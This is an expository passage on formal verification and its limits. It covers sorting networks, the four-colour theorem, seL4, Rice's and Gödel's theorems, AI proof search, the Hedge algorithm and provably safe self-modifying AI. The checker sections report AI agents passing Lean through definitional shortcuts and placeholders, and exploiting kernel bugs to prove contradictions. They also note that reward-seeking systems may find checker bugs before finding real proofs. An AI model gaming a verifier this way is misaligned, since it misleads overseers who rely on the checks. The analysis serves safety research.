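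For this reason engineers often use abstract interpretation to prove modest properties of very large programs. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser the Cousots helped to build, examined the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C. It proved that the software has no errors such as division by zero, though not that it flies the aircraft correctly, and it raised no false alarms. Cousot points out that a tool that always finishes and never misses an error must raise false alarms on some programs, but that designers can eliminate all or nearly all of them for a particular family of programs and properties.

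The designers of an analysis still have to decide what information it keeps. If they choose badly, it raises false alarms and leaves true claims unproved. But as long as the abstraction is sound, no unforeseen value of x can make a proved claim false.

### Testing with zeros and ones

An abstraction can sometimes shrink an enormous set of inputs to a list short enough to test. A good example is the sorting network, a circuit of comparators that each receive two numbers and send the smaller to the upper wire and the larger to the lower wire. The designer fixes the positions of the comparators in advance, so the network makes the same comparisons whatever numbers arrive. For 16 inputs, Wolfram Science gives 60 as the smallest number of comparisons known to be enough.

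By the zero-one principle, a sorting network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones correctly sorts every sequence of numbers. A network with 16 wires can therefore be checked on 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sequences, which takes a computer well under a second, instead of on all of the about 21 trillion orders in which 16 different numbers can arrive.

A faulty network with three wires shows why the principle works. It compares the top two numbers and then the bottom two. If the input is 5, 9, 2, the first comparator changes nothing and the second swaps 9 and 2, so the output is 5, 2, 9, which isn't sorted. If we replace every number up to 2 with a zero and every larger number with a one, the input becomes 1, 1, 0 and the output becomes 1, 0, 1, which is out of order in the same place.

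Har-Peled (2018) proves the general case in *Sorting Networks*. Suppose that for some input, a network puts a larger number above a smaller number s. Replacing every number up to s with 0 and every number above s with 1 never reverses the order of two numbers, so a comparator given the replaced numbers outputs the replaced versions of its original results. By induction on the layers of comparators, the same is true of the whole network. Its output then has a 1 above a 0, so the network also fails on a sequence of zeros and ones. Therefore, a network that sorts all such sequences sorts every input. Adding a third comparator on the top two wires repairs the small network, and eight tests confirm it.

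Dijkstra's warning about black boxes applies to this argument. A program that sorts every list correctly, except that it returns any list containing 7,919 unchanged, would pass all 65,536 tests. The tests are sufficient only for a mechanism that does nothing except compare and swap in fixed positions, and an engineer can establish that only by looking inside. None of the tests can be left out, either. According to Wolfram Science, designers who allow even one sequence of zeros and ones to come out wrong need far fewer comparisons.

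### Four colours and 633 configurations

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border, not just a point, have different colours. There are infinitely many maps, with no limit on their size, so the proof needs a more elaborate reduction than the zero-one principle.

Francis Guthrie posed the four-colour problem in 1852. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that mathematicians accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994) gave a simpler proof of the same type in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, after they tried to read the original and soon gave up.

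All of these proofs start from the assumption that the theorem is false, so that there is a smallest map for which four colours aren't enough. If this map contained a region with just three neighbours, we could merge that region with one of them to get a smaller map, for which four colours would be enough. After colouring the smaller map, we could restore the region and give it a colour its neighbours don't use, because they use at most three. Four colours would then be enough for the original map, so a smallest counterexample can't contain such a region. Mathematicians call a piece of a map reducible if a smallest counterexample can't contain it.

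Kempe invented a trick for colouring a region with four neighbours. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. We collect every region that can be reached from the red neighbour by crossing only red and green regions. If the green neighbour isn't in the collection, we swap red and green throughout it, which turns the red neighbour green and makes red available for the middle region. If the green neighbour is in the collection, an unbroken chain of red and green regions separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so the same swap will work with blue and yellow.

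Once we adjust a map so that exactly three borders meet at every corner, its regions have fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one region has five or fewer. Kempe's list of kinds of region was complete, and he was right about regions with up to four neighbours. For five, he relied on two colour swaps in a row, and the first swap can spoil the second, so his proof failed even though it addressed every kind of region.

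The later proofs use larger groups of regions, called configurations, instead of the region with five neighbours. Robertson and colleagues use 633 configurations. They prove that none of these can occur in a smallest counterexample, and that every smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. So no smallest counterexample exists, and the theorem follows.

A computer proves the first of these claims. For each configuration, it considers the possible colourings of the surrounding ring of regions and checks that none could prevent the whole map from being coloured. Gonthier reports in *Formal Proof* that a ring of 14 regions leads to about 20 million cases, and that 137 of the 633 configurations have rings of that size. Robertson and colleagues thought that a person could check the second claim, that the list is complete, by hand in a few months, or a computer could in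 a few minutes.

*AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describes this kind of proof as reducing an infinite class of graphs to a finite, representative set. The description is fair if "representative" isn't taken to mean a sample of maps. The set consists of configurations, which are fragments that can each occur in infinitely many maps, and the check on each configuration is valid whatever lies beyond the ring around it. Colouring 633 maps, or even 633 million, would not have ruled out another map that needed a fifth colour.

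Some mathematicians were uneasy about the computer's part in the proof of the four color theorem because the program might contain a mistake, which running it again would only repeat. Gonthier removed this worry in 2005 with a formal proof of the entire theorem in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. He wrote a program that checks configurations and proved that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. That proof is long, but much shorter than the case analysis would be if written out, and it lets each proof by 20 million cases take only a few lines and a computation. The enumeration therefore depends on a universal claim about the checking program, which Gonthier proved for an arbitrary configuration.

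*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of separate places where a map can be simplified grows in proportion to the map's size, rather than guaranteeing just one. This lets a computer colour large maps much faster than before. The proof uses more than 8,200 configurations. Showing that they are sufficient means covering more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, too many for any computer to examine one at a time. The program instead sorts the neighbourhoods into groups as it goes, each narrow enough to analyse in one go but broad enough to keep the number of groups manageable. With 256 processor cores, all the checks took a couple of hours.

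Inoue and colleagues didn't have to foresee what would be on their list. They ran the program with an incomplete list to find neighbourhoods that contained none of the configurations, looked for new configurations to cover these, and repeated the process until it found none. Nobody needs to look at the finished list. Their result has a weakness that Gonthier's doesn't, which is that they haven't formally verified the programs, so readers have to convince themselves that the code does what the paper describes.

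So some general proofs do go through a list, but it lists kinds of case, which the abstraction determines. The kinds can depend on whether a number fits into r, which inputs are above a threshold, or which configuration a map contains. Infinitely many particulars can belong to a finite number of kinds, and somebody can prove that the list covers them all. Sextus's dilemma leaves out this possibility. He thought that nobody could review all the particulars because they are infinite.

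### A verified operating system kernel

The same methods work on software that people use, although they are expensive. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other programs on a machine may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had used the proof assistant Isabelle to carry out a formal proof about its roughly 8,700 lines of C.

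They proved that an abstract specification allows everything the C code does, which makes the specification a sound overapproximation of the kernel. For example, the specification lets the kernel run any ready program next, while the C code follows a definite order. Any property that holds for every permitted choice therefore also holds for the choice the code makes. It follows from the proof that no sequence of requests, however strange, can make the kernel crash, follow an invalid memory address or get stuck in an endless loop, provided the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of unverified code behave as the proof assumes.

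Much of the work was finding and proving invariants. Some concern memory, such as the invariant that no two kernel objects overlap. Others state that a reference always leads to an object of the right type, or that the kernel's linked lists end where they should. The team had to show that every kernel operation preserves all the invariants. Because the number of operations is finite, the team could prove this for each one, and together these proofs cover every order in which programs might call them. The team later proved that the kernel can prevent a program from changing or reading data it has no permission to use.

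Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years and ran to some 200,000 lines. Nine of those years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the team estimated that a proof for a second kernel of the same kind would take six person-years.

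## When a general proof cannot be had, and how proofs are found

Klein and colleagues wrote seL4 with its proof in mind, but most programmers don't work that way. In 2012 Mark Waser, who writes on machine ethics, raised a technical form of the objection that concerns programs in general. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who hoped that people could prove an advanced AI safe. Waser argued that by Rice's theorem, only systems with fully specified, countable inputs have provable properties. (A set is countable if a numbered list, even an endless one, can include all its members, as with the whole numbers.) He concluded that a system can't have both unbounded learning and provable properties, because a system that keeps learning without limit will meet inputs that nobody specified.

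If he is right, proof works for multipliers and microkernels but not for anything that learns.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, such as halting on every input or always returning an even number. Two programs that give the same results on the same inputs either both have such a property or both lack it. Rice proved that if the property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and some don't, no program can examine an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as containing a loop.

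The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result about the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". If we give D its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

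Suppose a program R could always tell whether a program returns an even number for every whole number n. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we could then write a program Q that runs M on w, ignores the result, and returns n² + n, which is always even. Q returns an even number for every n if M halts on w, and never returns anything if M runs forever. R's answer about Q would therefore tell us whether M halts on w. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so R can't exist either.

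The same construction works for other properties. If a program that never returns anything lacks the property, we replace n² + n with a program that has it. If the program that never returns anything has the property, we use one that lacks it and reverse R's answers.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but any particular program may still have a proof. R would have had to handle the program that multiplies by repeated addition, and that program's proof took only a few lines. A tool can even accept every program as input if it sometimes answers "don't know", as the analysers that Cousot describes do when they raise false alarms.

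An engineer who needs a guarantee can also avoid writing programs like Q, whose behaviour depends on whether an unrelated computation ever ends. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provable safety for AI, recommends "designing for verification" in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Waser's condition about countable inputs doesn't separate the provable from the unprovable. The programs in Rice's theorem take whole numbers as inputs, which are countable and fully specified, yet the theorem holds for them. Georg Cantor proved that no list can include all the real numbers, but we can still prove that x² ≥ 0 for every real number x. The proof needs only two cases, because x² is either a product of two negative numbers, which is positive, or a product of two numbers that aren't negative, which isn't negative either.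 This covers every real number, even though nobody could foresee them one by one, since any given language has only countably many expressions and so has no name for most of them.

Unbounded learning can coexist with a provable property too. For example, a program could let a learner of any kind run for one minute, take the whole number k that the learner has produced (or 0 if it has produced none), and return 2k. The result is always an even number, no matter what the learner has learned, as long as the learner can't alter the code around it. This guarantee is very modest, but it refutes the claim that a program can never have both.

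Waser's worry is partly justified. If a learning system can turn itself into any program, no checker can approve all its safe versions and reject all its unsafe ones. A checker that never approves an unsafe version must reject some safe ones. Omohundro accepts this tradeoff. He wants infrastructure to refuse any AI request that doesn't come with a proof that it obeys the rules.

### Safe systems without a proof

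Gödel's sentence G and Goodstein's theorem are true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove them. Such sentences are easy to turn into claims about safety. Suppose a controller goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, checks whether each one encodes a proof in Peano arithmetic that 0 = 1, and opens a dangerous valve if it ever finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof, and the valve stays shut. But Gödel also showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the valve stays shut.

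Set theory can prove the valve safe, because it proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But if we rewrite the controller to look for a contradiction in set theory instead, set theory can't prove the valve safe. The same applies to any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

This raises a difficulty for Omohundro's claim in the LessWrong discussion that "if the system is actually safe, there is a proof of that". He bases the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from the axioms if it is true under every interpretation that makes the axioms true. (Logicians call such an interpretation a model, which is a different sense of the word from the one used above.)

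However, a system can be safe even if the claim that it is safe is false under some of those interpretations. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of structures with extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of these structures, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "the number of a proof that 0 = 1". The claim that the valve stays shut is false there, so the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee a proof of it. The real controller is still safe, because it counts only through ordinary numbers, and none of them is the number of such a proof.

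In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) add the premise that even the largest computers have only finitely many states. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must therefore be a way to violate it. This is correct for a finite machine with an exact mathematical description, although the completeness theorem isn't the best reason for it. One can list every state the machine can reach and check that none is dangerous, and the list is a proof. A real version of the valve controller would eventually run out of memory, so it has a proof of this kind.

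Such a proof may be far too long to write down. A computer with a gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible memory states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. The argument from finite machines shows that a proof exists, but the proof it provides is the case-by-case review that Sextus thought impossible. Omohundro notes that proofs about complex systems can be large, so he wants engineers to design systems with verification in mind.

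For many safety claims, someone who finds a proof needs to trust only that the formal system they used is consistent. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a claim of the form "for every n, the program does no harm in its first n steps" is true if a consistent system proves it. (Logicians call a universal claim Π₁ if a calculation can settle each of its instances.) If the program did harm at step 1,000,000, the system could reproduce those million steps and prove that the harm occurred. It would then prove both the safety claim and its negation, which a consistent system can't do.

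### Four pigeons and three holes

The length of a proof also depends on the kinds of statements it is allowed to use. If four pigeons sit in three holes, at least two of them share a hole. People can see this without checking every possible arrangement, but one widely used method of proof has to do something close to checking them all.

The method is called resolution. Call the holes A, B and C, and let 1A mean that pigeon 1 is in hole A. We assume that the principle is false and write the assumption as a set of clauses, statements joined by "or". Four of the clauses give each pigeon a hole, such as

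1A or 1B or 1C

Another 18 prevent pigeons from sharing, such as

not 1A or not 3A

Resolution has a single rule. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, we may drop both and join what remains. The goal is to reach an empty clause, which is a contradiction.

The clause for pigeon 3 is "3A or 3B or 3C". Combining it with "not 1A or not 3A" gives "3B or 3C or not 1A". Combining this with "not 2B or not 3B" gives "3C or not 1A or not 2B". So if pigeon 1 is in A and pigeon 2 is in B, pigeon 3 must be in C. Two similar steps show the same for pigeon 4. But pigeons 3 and 4 can't both be in C, so two more steps give "not 1A or not 2B".

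Ruling out one placement of the first two pigeons took six steps. They can go in different holes in six ways, so ruling out all of these placements takes 36 steps. Nine more steps show that pigeon 1 isn't in A, B or C, and the last three combine these results with pigeon 1's own clause to reach the empty clause. The whole proof takes 48 steps, far fewer than the 4,096 ways to assign true or false to the 12 basic statements.

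With more holes, the number of placements grows very quickly. There are cleverer resolution proofs, but Armin Haken showed in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that for n + 1 pigeons and n holes, every resolution proof needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

Stephen Cook had already found a way out in 1976. He used extended resolution, which has the same rule but lets the author introduce a new letter as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. In our case we send pigeon 4 away and close hole C. If one of the other pigeons was in C, it moves into the hole pigeon 4 has left. Let 1A* mean that pigeon 1 is in A after the move. The definition is

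1A* = 1A, or both 1C and 4A

We define 1B*, 2A* and the rest in the same way, making six new statements in all. From the old clauses we can derive that each of the three remaining pigeons has one of the two remaining holes, and that no two share a hole. For example, two pigeons could end up together in A only if both were in A before, both were in C before, or one was in A along with pigeon 4. The old clauses exclude all three cases.

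We now have the same puzzle with three pigeons and two holes. Another round leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is a contradiction. Each round takes a moderate number of steps, and the total for n holes grows roughly as n⁴.

Cook's definitions serve the same purpose as invariants and abstractions in proofs about programs. They make it possible to describe the arrangement that remains after a pigeon leaves, wherever the pigeons were. Many automatic circuit checkers search in ways equivalent to resolution, so they can fail on a problem that involves counting even though a short proof exists in a richer language. The objection is right about authors who are confined to a weak language, since they may have to go through something like a list of cases.

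A richer language doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. For Peano arithmetic, nobody can calculate from the length of a claim how long its shortest proof might be. If someone could, a computer could solve the halting problem. Whenever a program M halts on w, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because the record of the run supplies the proof. To decide whether M halts on w, the computer would try every proof up to the calculated length and answer "no" if none showed that M halts.

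### A theorem about trusted AI

A recent theorem seems to support Waser's conclusion. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, as they define these terms, no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at the same time. Their system receives a problem and either answers it or returns "don't know". It is safe if it never gives a false answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, whether because of a proof, experience or something else. It counts as an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

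In the simplest version of their proof, the system A judges whether programs always halt. A itself always halts and gives the same answer to the same question. We write a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A answers that the program always halts, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops immediately. If A is safe, it can't give that answer, because doing so would make the answer false. So the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that the program always halts, but A can never give that answer, so A isn't an AGI.

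The theorem follows from its definitions, but they are unusual. An assistant that gave an accurate recipe for a poison to anyone who asked would be safe in this sense. The 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result much better. It also extends the theorem from halting to every property covered by Rice's theorem, if A always halts and running A doesn't by itself give a program the property.

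The human's advantage over A is also limited. Her proof assumes that A is accurate and proves nothing if it isn't. She can give the right answer only because somebody built the program around A. If a program could consult her and do the opposite of what she predicted, she couldn't give the right answer either. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't mean to show that human reasoning is superior, and they acknowledge that A might still solve a vast number of other problems.

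More importantly for guarantees, the theorem does not prevent people from proving that A is accurate on every input. A system that always answers "don't know" is accurate, and so is a more useful one that declares a program safe only when it has found a correct proof. But an accurate system must leave open some questions that the people who trust it can answer.

Limiting the running time doesn't remove this problem. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it won't halt within T steps. If A runs for slightly less than T steps, it has to answer "don't know" about that program. A finite machine can therefore have a short safety proof that a particular verifier can't produce without running for almost as long as the machine.

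### Letting an untrusted searcher look for proofs

In principle, a computer can find any proof that exists by trying every string of symbols in order of length. The number of strings grows exponentially with length, so this is hopeless in practice, but checking a finished proof is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a formal proof system in which a 300-line Python program can check any proof in time proportional to its length.

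Because of this difference, it doesn't matter where a proof comes from. Suppose a language model looks for an invariant of the multiplication program. If it proposes r ≤ a·b, the checker rejects it. If it then proposes r = a·i and 0 ≤ i ≤ b, the checker accepts, whether the model reasoned well, guessed or copied the line from a textbook. A bad proposal only wastes time. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* contains Omohundro's most ambitious version of this idea, in which people could specify a task exactly, give it to a powerful AI they don't trust, and use the answer only if a checker confirms the accompanying proof.

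Progress on this kind of search has been fast. VERINA is a test set of 189 small programs with specifications. Its creators reported in 2025 that the best model they tried proved 4.9 per cent of them in one attempt. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, settled all 189.

The EasyProver system uses Anthropic's Fable 5, a commercial language model, without further training. A stuck agent can pass parts of the problem to other agents. Each of these starts with an empty memory and returns a lemma, a counterexample or partial findings. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. No agent can change the statement to be proved, and a separate program, Lean Comparator, accepts a proof only if it is complete and uses only permitted axioms.

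| Test set | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | university competition mathematics | 669 of 672 proved |
| IMO 2026 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 6 of 6 proved |
| VERINA | small programs | 189 of 189 settled |
| NTP4VC | proof obligations from industrial software | 597 of 600 settled |
| AEGIS | programs translated from Rust | 1,054 of 2,000 proved |

"Settled" means that the system proved either the statement or its negation. On NTP4VC it found 588 proofs and nine refutations.

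Ganguly and colleagues built the last test set because the others had become too easy. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about the translated programs. Proofs about such code have to deal with numbers of limited size, array positions that might not exist and machine-generated loops. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved two thirds of those about easy puzzles and 37.6 per cent of those about hard ones.

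A model on its own can do far worse. In *LEAP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had 128 attempts at each of 60 olympiad-style problems and formally proved 20 per cent of the basic ones and 3.3 per cent of the advanced ones. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test their own model without the surrounding system, so their results don't show how much the system contributed. They also can't rule out that the model saw informal solutions to some competition problems in training. That would make the scores less impressive but wouldn't affect the validity of the proofs.

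Large existing programs are harder still, because no one has formalized most of the code around a change. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took 500 real bug reports with known repairs and produced a specification, a verified implementation and a proof for each. They described the unchanged functions with assumptions, which they tested. Proofs are worth the trouble because tests miss errors. About a quarter of the repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still failed on some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of bugs it resolved from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent, but the model gained nothing when it had to write the specification itself.

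Even here, part of the guarantee comes from testing. The original programs are in Python, but the proofs are about versions written in a language made for verification. Ma and colleagues compared each verified version with the repaired Python code on at least 100,000 inputs, which is good evidence that they agree but doesn't prove it.

### Whether the checker deserves trust

People can rely on a proof without trusting whatever found it, but only if the proof is checked strictly enough. Some failures so far have come from lax checking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports on a group of AI agents whose work passed Lean on 71 tasks, 34 of them through a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Placeholders are easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses.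 That list may not expose a misleading definition, because the proof itself can be correct.

Lean itself has also had bugs. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), versions before 4.20.0 could report success for a theorem that had never passed the ordinary check, and at least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this. That bug was outside the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, but later bugs were inside it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* reports that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug found with the help of an OpenAI model, and that version 4.34.0 fixed three more problems found by AI testing. An AI agent had turned one of those three into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

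*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from such bugs that people are wrong to trust automatic checkers. The paper claims that Lean's kernel accepted false proofs by AI systems, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It also argues that people can't notice every flaw when machines produce so many proofs.

The bugs refute Lean's advertised promise of "absolute correctness". They matter especially when a capable AI is searching for proofs, because a system rewarded for accepted proofs may find a bug in the checker before it finds a proof. But repairing one checker is much easier than inspecting thousands of proofs, and anyone can then rerun the old proofs through the repaired checker. Ganguly and colleagues used Lean 4.32, which is older than the version with the last three repairs. Nothing suggests that their proofs exploit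 a bug, but they checked the proofs with their own setup, so a second check with a repaired or independent kernel would add assurance.

Researchers can also prove that a checker is sound, which covers every proof it could receive, including those by searchers nobody has built yet. *Keel* (2026) presents such a checker for Linux, which lets programs run inside the operating system's core only if they pass a safety check. The paper proves that the checker's logic is sound, that it doesn't leak memory, and that its running time grows only in proportion to its input. It also reports bugs in the checker that this one is meant to replace, found partly through a failed proof.

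Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped develop the proofs, but Lean checked every one, so the proofs' correctness does not depend on either tool. The guarantee for Keel therefore depends on Lean's kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* lists ways to reduce that dependence: checking the same proof with an independent program, proving Lean's kernel correct in another formal system, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to read.

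## Guarantees about strategies, learners and programs that rewrite themselves

Keel and seL4 will have the same code next year unless somebody edits it. Waser's doubt was about systems that keep learning. Their makers can't say what they will be doing next year, because that depends on what happens to them in the meantime. Similarly, a game player's moves depend on an opponent she can't predict.

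### A strategy that wins every game

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the pile has 400 counters and your opponent moves first. Whenever he takes k counters, you take 4 − k, so each pair of moves removes four.

The invariant is that the pile is a multiple of 4 whenever it is his turn. This is true at the start, and each pair of moves preserves it. He can never take the last counter, because any nonempty pile he faces has at least four counters and he may take at most three. After 100 pairs of moves the pile is empty, and you made the last move.

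The opponent has three options at each of his 100 moves, so he can play in 3¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A player who has learned the rule can promise before the game begins that she will win, although she doesn't yet know any of her moves.

The proof holds for any player who follows "take 4 − k", including a program that found the rule by trial and error. But suppose she learned her rule by watching games in which the first player always took two. "Take 4 − k" and "take two" fit those games equally well, so she could not tell which rule she had learned, however many of them she watched. If she learned "take two" and her opponent opens by taking one, her reply leaves 397 counters. He takes one more, and now she is the one facing a multiple of 4.

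### A learner that does almost as well as its best option

The counter player's rule never changes, but a learner's behaviour also depends on its past. The Hedge algorithm is a well-studied example of a learner. Suppose a program has to choose one of ten routes for each of 10,000 deliveries. After each delivery, a traffic service reports a loss for every route, from 0 for no delay to 1 for the worst possible delay. The losses may follow a pattern, change without warning or come from somebody who wants the program to fail.

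*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, sets out the algorithm in a few lines:

1. Give each choice a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. When the losses arrive, multiply each choice's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.
4. Go back to step 2.

With η = 0.043, a route with the worst delay keeps about 96 per cent of its weight, and a route with no delay keeps all of it. Once a route's total loss exceeds another's by 100, it has about 1/73 of the other's weight. The program then rarely picks it, though the probability of picking it stays above zero.

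Regret is how much more a learner has lost than the best fixed choice would have lost on the same sequence. Here the best fixed choice is the single route with the smallest total delay over all 10,000 deliveries, which nobody can identify until the end.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. An adversary who could predict the program's pick could give that route a loss of 1 every time and the other nine a loss of 0. The program would lose 10,000 in total. The losses of the ten routes would also add up to 10,000, so the best route would have lost at most 1,000, and the regret would be at least 9,000.

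To find a limit on Hedge's regret, we follow the total weight of all the choices. With N choices, it starts at N. In any round, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of the choices and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on their losses. The loss that Hedge can expect in this round is the average m = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + … Step 3 multiplies the total weight by

p₁e^(−ηℓ₁) + p₂e^(−ηℓ₂) + …

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 implies that this factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), provided all the losses lie between 0 and 1. (If η = 1 and the losses are 0 and 1 with equal probability, for example, the factor is 0.684 and the limit is 0.687.)

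Now let T be the number of rounds and L the sum of Hedge's expected losses. Multiplying the limits for all the rounds gives

final total weight ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

If the best choice has lost L* in total, its own weight is e^(−ηL*). The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so

e^(−ηL*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the first term large, and a large η does the same to the second. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the terms equal and gives

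regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. For ten routes, the bound is about 107 over 10,000 deliveries, or roughly 0.01 per delivery, and 1,073 over a million deliveries, or 0.001 per delivery.

This proof assumes nothing about the losses except that they lie between 0 and 1. An adversary who knows the algorithm, all the past losses and the current weights therefore still can't push the expected regret above 107, as long as he doesn't know the next random draw. The proof holds even though nobody can say which route the program will favour at delivery 6,000.

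The bound limits expected loss, so the actual loss can be higher by chance. A standard inequality for sums of random quantities shows that the program's actual regret stays below about 259 with probability at least 99 per cent.

Published versions of the guarantee differ in strength. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) prove √(2T ln N), which is exactly twice as large, and leave a tighter analysis as an exercise. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), which uses Hedge within a larger algorithm, considers only an adversary who fixes everything in advance. Our learning rate also requires knowing T beforehand. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), a rate that shrinks over time removes this requirement and gives √(T ln N) for every T at once, or about 152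 in our example.

The same paper reports that, in the worst case, no algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to √(T ln N). On easier data this bound is often too pessimistic. The regret of a program that always picks the route with the smallest total loss so far may stop growing on such data, but the program's choices are predictable, so the adversary described above can make its regret large.

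### What small regret leaves open

An algorithm can have small regret and still perform terribly. If every route has a loss of 0.9 on each of 10,000 deliveries, the best route loses 9,000 in total, and so does Hedge.

The guarantee also compares Hedge only with taking the same route every time. Suppose one route is clear on even-numbered deliveries and blocked on odd-numbered ones, a second route is the reverse, and the remaining eight are always blocked. Always taking either of the first two routes loses 5,000. A driver who alternated between them to avoid the blockages would lose nothing, but Hedge could lose up to 5,107 under the guarantee.

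The programmer can improve on this by adding rules such as "alternate between the first two" to the list of routes. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of N, a list of a million rules raises it only to 263. The makers of a Hedge program still have to think of the options it should compete with, even though they don't have to foresee what will happen to it.

Regret is also calculated from the losses as they occurred. If heavy use of one bridge causes it to close for repairs, every later delay differs from what it would have been under another choice, and the bound doesn't reflect this. The bound also gives disasters no special treatment. A courier can tolerate 107 ruined deliveries, but the operator of a reactor can't accept even one meltdown, however good the average.

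### Programs that replace themselves

Hedge changes its weights but never its four steps, so the proof can rely on the steps. A program that rewrites its own code could change its steps too, and after enough rewriting its makers might not recognize anything in it.

Suppose the program controls a valve that must stay shut when the pressure is high. Its makers let it replace itself with a new version only if it has a correct proof that the new version will keep the valve shut at high pressure and will use this same rule for its own replacement. The makers prove that the first version has both properties. Any version with both properties accepts only a successor that has them too. By induction, every version has them, including the millionth, which a program that doesn't exist yet may write in a way that no person could follow.

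Both halves of the rule are necessary. If it covered only the valve, the second version could control the valve perfectly but accept any replacement, and the third version could then open the valve at any time.

Yudkowsky wants proof here because small risks accumulate. If each change to a program has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a billion changes give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Testing could hardly rule out a risk that small. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion consecutive tests without a failure, and would have to repeat them for each change.

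In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post, Yudkowsky argues that mathematical proofs are as strong as their axioms. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms don't hold for the machine. The chance that the proofs mislead us is then about 1 per cent, whether the machine goes through one self-modification or a billion, because the same axioms support all the proofs. He doesn't claim that this makes anything absolutely safe, and he limits the argument to changes inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

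The figure of 63 per cent depends on the risks being independent and equal. If the first change has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the second 0.1 per cent, the third 0.01 per cent and so on, the total risk stays below 1.2 per cent however many changes follow. So proof isn't the only conceivable way to keep the total small. But anyone who relies on shrinking risks needs a reason to believe that they shrink, even for changes that nobody has seen.

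### The Löbian obstacle

People outside the program made the induction about the valve, and they could assume that correct proofs lead to true conclusions. A version of the program that tries to do part of this reasoning itself runs into a difficulty.

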